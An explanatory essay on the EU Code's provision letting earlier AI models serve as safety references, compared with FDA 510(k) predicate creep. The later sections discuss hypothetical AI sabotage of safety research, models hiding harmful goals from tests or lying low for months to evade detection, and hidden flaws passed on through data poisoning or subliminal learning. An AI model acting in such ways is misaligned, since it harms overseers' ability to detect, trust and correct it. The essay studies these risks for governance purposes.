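On the permissive reading, a similarly safe model that was exempted from outside evaluation can itself serve as a reference. A reference must have completed the full risk assessment, which developers must complete for every model before release, including similarly safe ones. The assessment's own rules allow the exemption, so a developer that uses it has still completed the assessment.

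On the strict reading, a model whose own assessment relied on a reference can't serve as a reference itself. If its reference loses that status, the developer may have to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the model's full assessment. This wording implies that the earlier assessment was incomplete, so the model never met the first condition for a reference. The strict reading also better fits the Code's instruction to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. But a developer could reasonably defend either reading.

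The permissive reading would allow capabilities to rise gradually. Suppose the first reference scores 60% on a benchmark of hacking ability, and each later model scores one point higher than the one before. Each increase might be small enough to ignore, but the tenth successor would score 70%. Comparing every model with the original reference would prevent this, much as a total ratio cap measured from model 0 limits drift in a chain of quantilizers.

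The permissive reading also makes it harder to withdraw trust. Suppose model C relies on model B, which relies on model A. If A loses its status as a reference, the developer has six months to reassess B or find another reference for it. The Code doesn't specify whether B remains a reference for C during that time. If C's six months begin only when B loses its own status, C could keep its exemptions for up to a year after the problem with A was discovered.

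It is also unclear what counts as a new model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, quotes Commission guidelines under which everything a developer trains from one large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. But when comparing models, the Code uses "model" to mean a single version. So a developer that retrains a released model might be able to use the earlier version as its reference, or might have to follow the rules for updating an existing model. Those rules require a new full assessment before release if the changes materially undermine the earlier safety justification.

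One clear benefit of the single-version rule is that a developer couldn't assume that evidence about Claude Fable 5.2 also applies to Claude Mythos 5.2, which has weaker safeguards.

### How developers have used the provision

The clearest public example in 2026 of using an earlier product as a safety reference is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI plans to review every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models, but it won't consider an update necessary for a model that is similarly safe or safer when compared with a reference model. The framework doesn't name any qualifying models or their reference models.

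OpenAI also states a related exemption more loosely than the Code does. The Code excuses a developer from a scheduled update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed. OpenAI's version requires only that the capabilities have not materially changed. This may just be a simplification, since the document is a public summary of OpenAI's full framework.

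METR's template includes the same exemptions, so other developers may adopt them. Nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of the provision in 2026, perhaps because enforcement is so recent. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, so it could clarify by mid-2027 whether exempted models can become references.

### Medical devices and their ancestors

The United States has used a similar system for medical devices since the 1970s. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer can bring a device to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called its predicate. The new device can then be a predicate for others. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) describes the 510(k) process as the main route to the US market.

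According to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, substantial equivalence supports the conclusion that a device introduces no new safety hazards and works at least as well as its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with. It doesn't show that the predicate was safe, so the new device may have the same flaws.

Small differences between devices can add up over a long chain, which is known as predicate creep. If each new surgical mesh were 5% lighter than its predicate, the fourteenth new mesh would weigh less than half as much as the original. Each comparison might still look reasonable because it covers only the latest change. Larger changes can also pass, because the process has no clear official definition of the terms that describe a device's purpose, and reviewers have applied them inconsistently. As a result, the FDA has over time cleared heavily altered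 and even novel devices as equivalent to established ones.

*Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* traces the ancestors of devices cleared in 2020 back to the earliest dates in the FDA's database. Many devices had only one or two direct predicates. The study uses similar wording as a rough sign of equivalence and suggests that the standard for each comparison has not changed since 2003. Even under a constant standard, devices can drift far from their ancestors over enough generations.

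Long chains can also begin with very little evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes that each have more than 100 descendants. Two of them, including Mersilene Mesh with 183 descendants, date from before 1976, and the FDA's website has no information about their safety or effectiveness. The legally required summaries for six others are missing from the FDA's database. The summaries for the remaining three mention laboratory tests but give no details or results, and none contains clinical data. Manufacturers may have had evidence that they didn't publish, but outsiders can't check whether the original devices deserved to be trusted as references for so many later ones.

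### Recalled predicates

The predicate-creep study cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a predicate that has been recalled. The risk grows over a long line of descent. If each device in a line independently had a 4.3% chance of relying on a recalled predicate, a line of ten comparisons would have a 36% chance of including at least one. Real lines are not independent, because many devices share ancestors, so a single bad predicate can affect a large family of devices while leaving others untouched.

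A device descended from a recalled predicate may still be safe, because the manufacturer may have corrected the fault or the recall may have concerned a part that the new device lacks. Researchers disagree about whether relying on predicates is unsound in general or only for high-risk and technologically complex devices.

General recall rates don't settle this question. Dhawan and colleagues found that 197 (6.2%) of the 3,194 plastic surgery devices the FDA cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2023 were later recalled. Only 11 (0.3% of all the devices) had a recall in the most serious class.

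*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared 510(k) with premarket approval, a stricter route that requires clinical trials. Of the recalled devices in its sample of 28,556, 97% had come through 510(k), largely because that is the usual route. Devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. But premarket approval is meant for riskier devices, so these higher hazards don't show that comparison with an earlier device is safer than direct testing. To learn how often faults pass from one device to the next, researchers would have to compare similar devices with and without recalled predicates.

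### How far the analogy applies to AI

Both systems allow old products to become references without meeting the current standard of evidence. Hundreds of later devices trace back to pre-1976 meshes, and a model released before July 2025 can be a reference under the EU Code. Both systems also compare a new product with an earlier one, so they can approve a series of small changes that nobody would have approved in one step. In both, a successor can inherit a hidden flaw, as experiments on subliminal learning showed for language models.

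The EU Code has stronger safeguards than 510(k) in some respects. Its benchmark rule excludes most models that are clearly more capable than their reference, so it doesn't suit a typical new generation of AI models. A developer would also struggle to use a model it had withdrawn for safety reasons as a reference, because the withdrawal would normally be a reason to think the model's risks were unacceptable.

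In other respects, AI models are harder to compare. Engineers can compare the material and dimensions of two meshes, but two models with equal benchmark scores may behave very differently in untested situations. Developers also replace models within months, so a chain of ten models could form before anyone discovers a fault in the first. However, a developer can run an old and a new model on the same requests and calculate how likely each is to produce a particular answer. It can also withdraw a hosted model within days, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, whereas a surgeon may have to operate again to remove a faulty mesh. A developer can't withdraw a model in this way once people have downloaded its weights.

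### Developers' arguments from earlier models

Developers also use earlier models to argue that new ones are safe. One of the most explicit arguments of this kind is in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The report covers the risk that the model would, on its own, contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by tampering with safety research.

Anthropic argues that people had used its earlier models so widely, including for high-stakes work, that they would probably have seen warning signs if the models consistently pursued harmful goals. The absence of such signs suggests that Anthropic's usual training process doesn't tend to create such goals. Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities, so Anthropic thinks Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have harmful goals either. It thinks a dramatic change between the two models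 was unlikely, and that its tests would probably have caught a smaller one.

Anthropic says this argument works only if the developer has experience with a similarly trained model that was not dramatically less capable and showed no significant warning signs despite close scrutiny. The argument can't show in advance that all future models will be safe. It could also fail if someone secretly corrupted the training data, changing a model's goals even though the intended training stayed the same. And a model might avoid detection so carefully that it did nothing noticeable for months, though Anthropic considers this very unlikely without earlier, clumsier failures in other models.

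Besides past experience, Anthropic's report relies on tests that found no dangerous goals in Opus 4.6, evidence that the model couldn't have hidden such goals from those tests, and limits to its ability to carry out complex plans unnoticed. Anthropic doesn't consider any of these sufficient on its own. Still, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) observes that much of the company's confidence rests on continuity with earlier models, which may not last.

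METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 were too large for that model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6. METR wanted experimental evidence that similar changes in the past had not strongly affected a model's behaviour. Such evidence would help to justify a high φ, the confidence that a new version is no worse than the old one. METR classed this as a minor issue and agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

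METR did, however, give weight to Opus 4.6's own record. It would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. A model's own record is more direct evidence than a predecessor's, but it isn't available when the developer decides whether to release the model.

Anthropic's report also covers some future models, and lists the claims that must remain true for the assessment to apply to them. This usefully limits trust by comparison, because reviewers can check whether the conditions still hold. METR mostly agreed with the list but recommended adding the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards. If one did, the model could have more opportunities for sabotage even if its behaviour stayed the same.

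In April, Anthropic (2026) again included a section on experience with prior models in its risk update on Mythos Preview. But the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was unusually large, which makes it harder to meet the argument's condition that the earlier model not be dramatically less capable.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also reports that a separate safeguard, filters meant to block help with biological weapons, did not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months, until April 2026. Anyone who uses a deployed model as a reference therefore has to check which safeguards were active, not just which ones the developer had announced.

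OpenAI's framework relies less on earlier models. Its risk assessments may use insights from other deployed models, but OpenAI bases release decisions mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities and on the strength of its safeguards. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, it may treat the model as having done so.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests, in its recommendations for the whole industry, that a developer could write one risk analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. This would allow broader use of comparison and save work on minor updates, but the developer would need a clear rule for when a new model falls outside the category.

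Comparison with a deployed model is also becoming relevant to models that the public never uses. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's August report describes two internal models partly by comparing them with earlier ones. One is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The other is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic plans to use it only inside the company. If Anthropic later trains a public model from the second one, that model's immediate predecessor will have no track record of public use.
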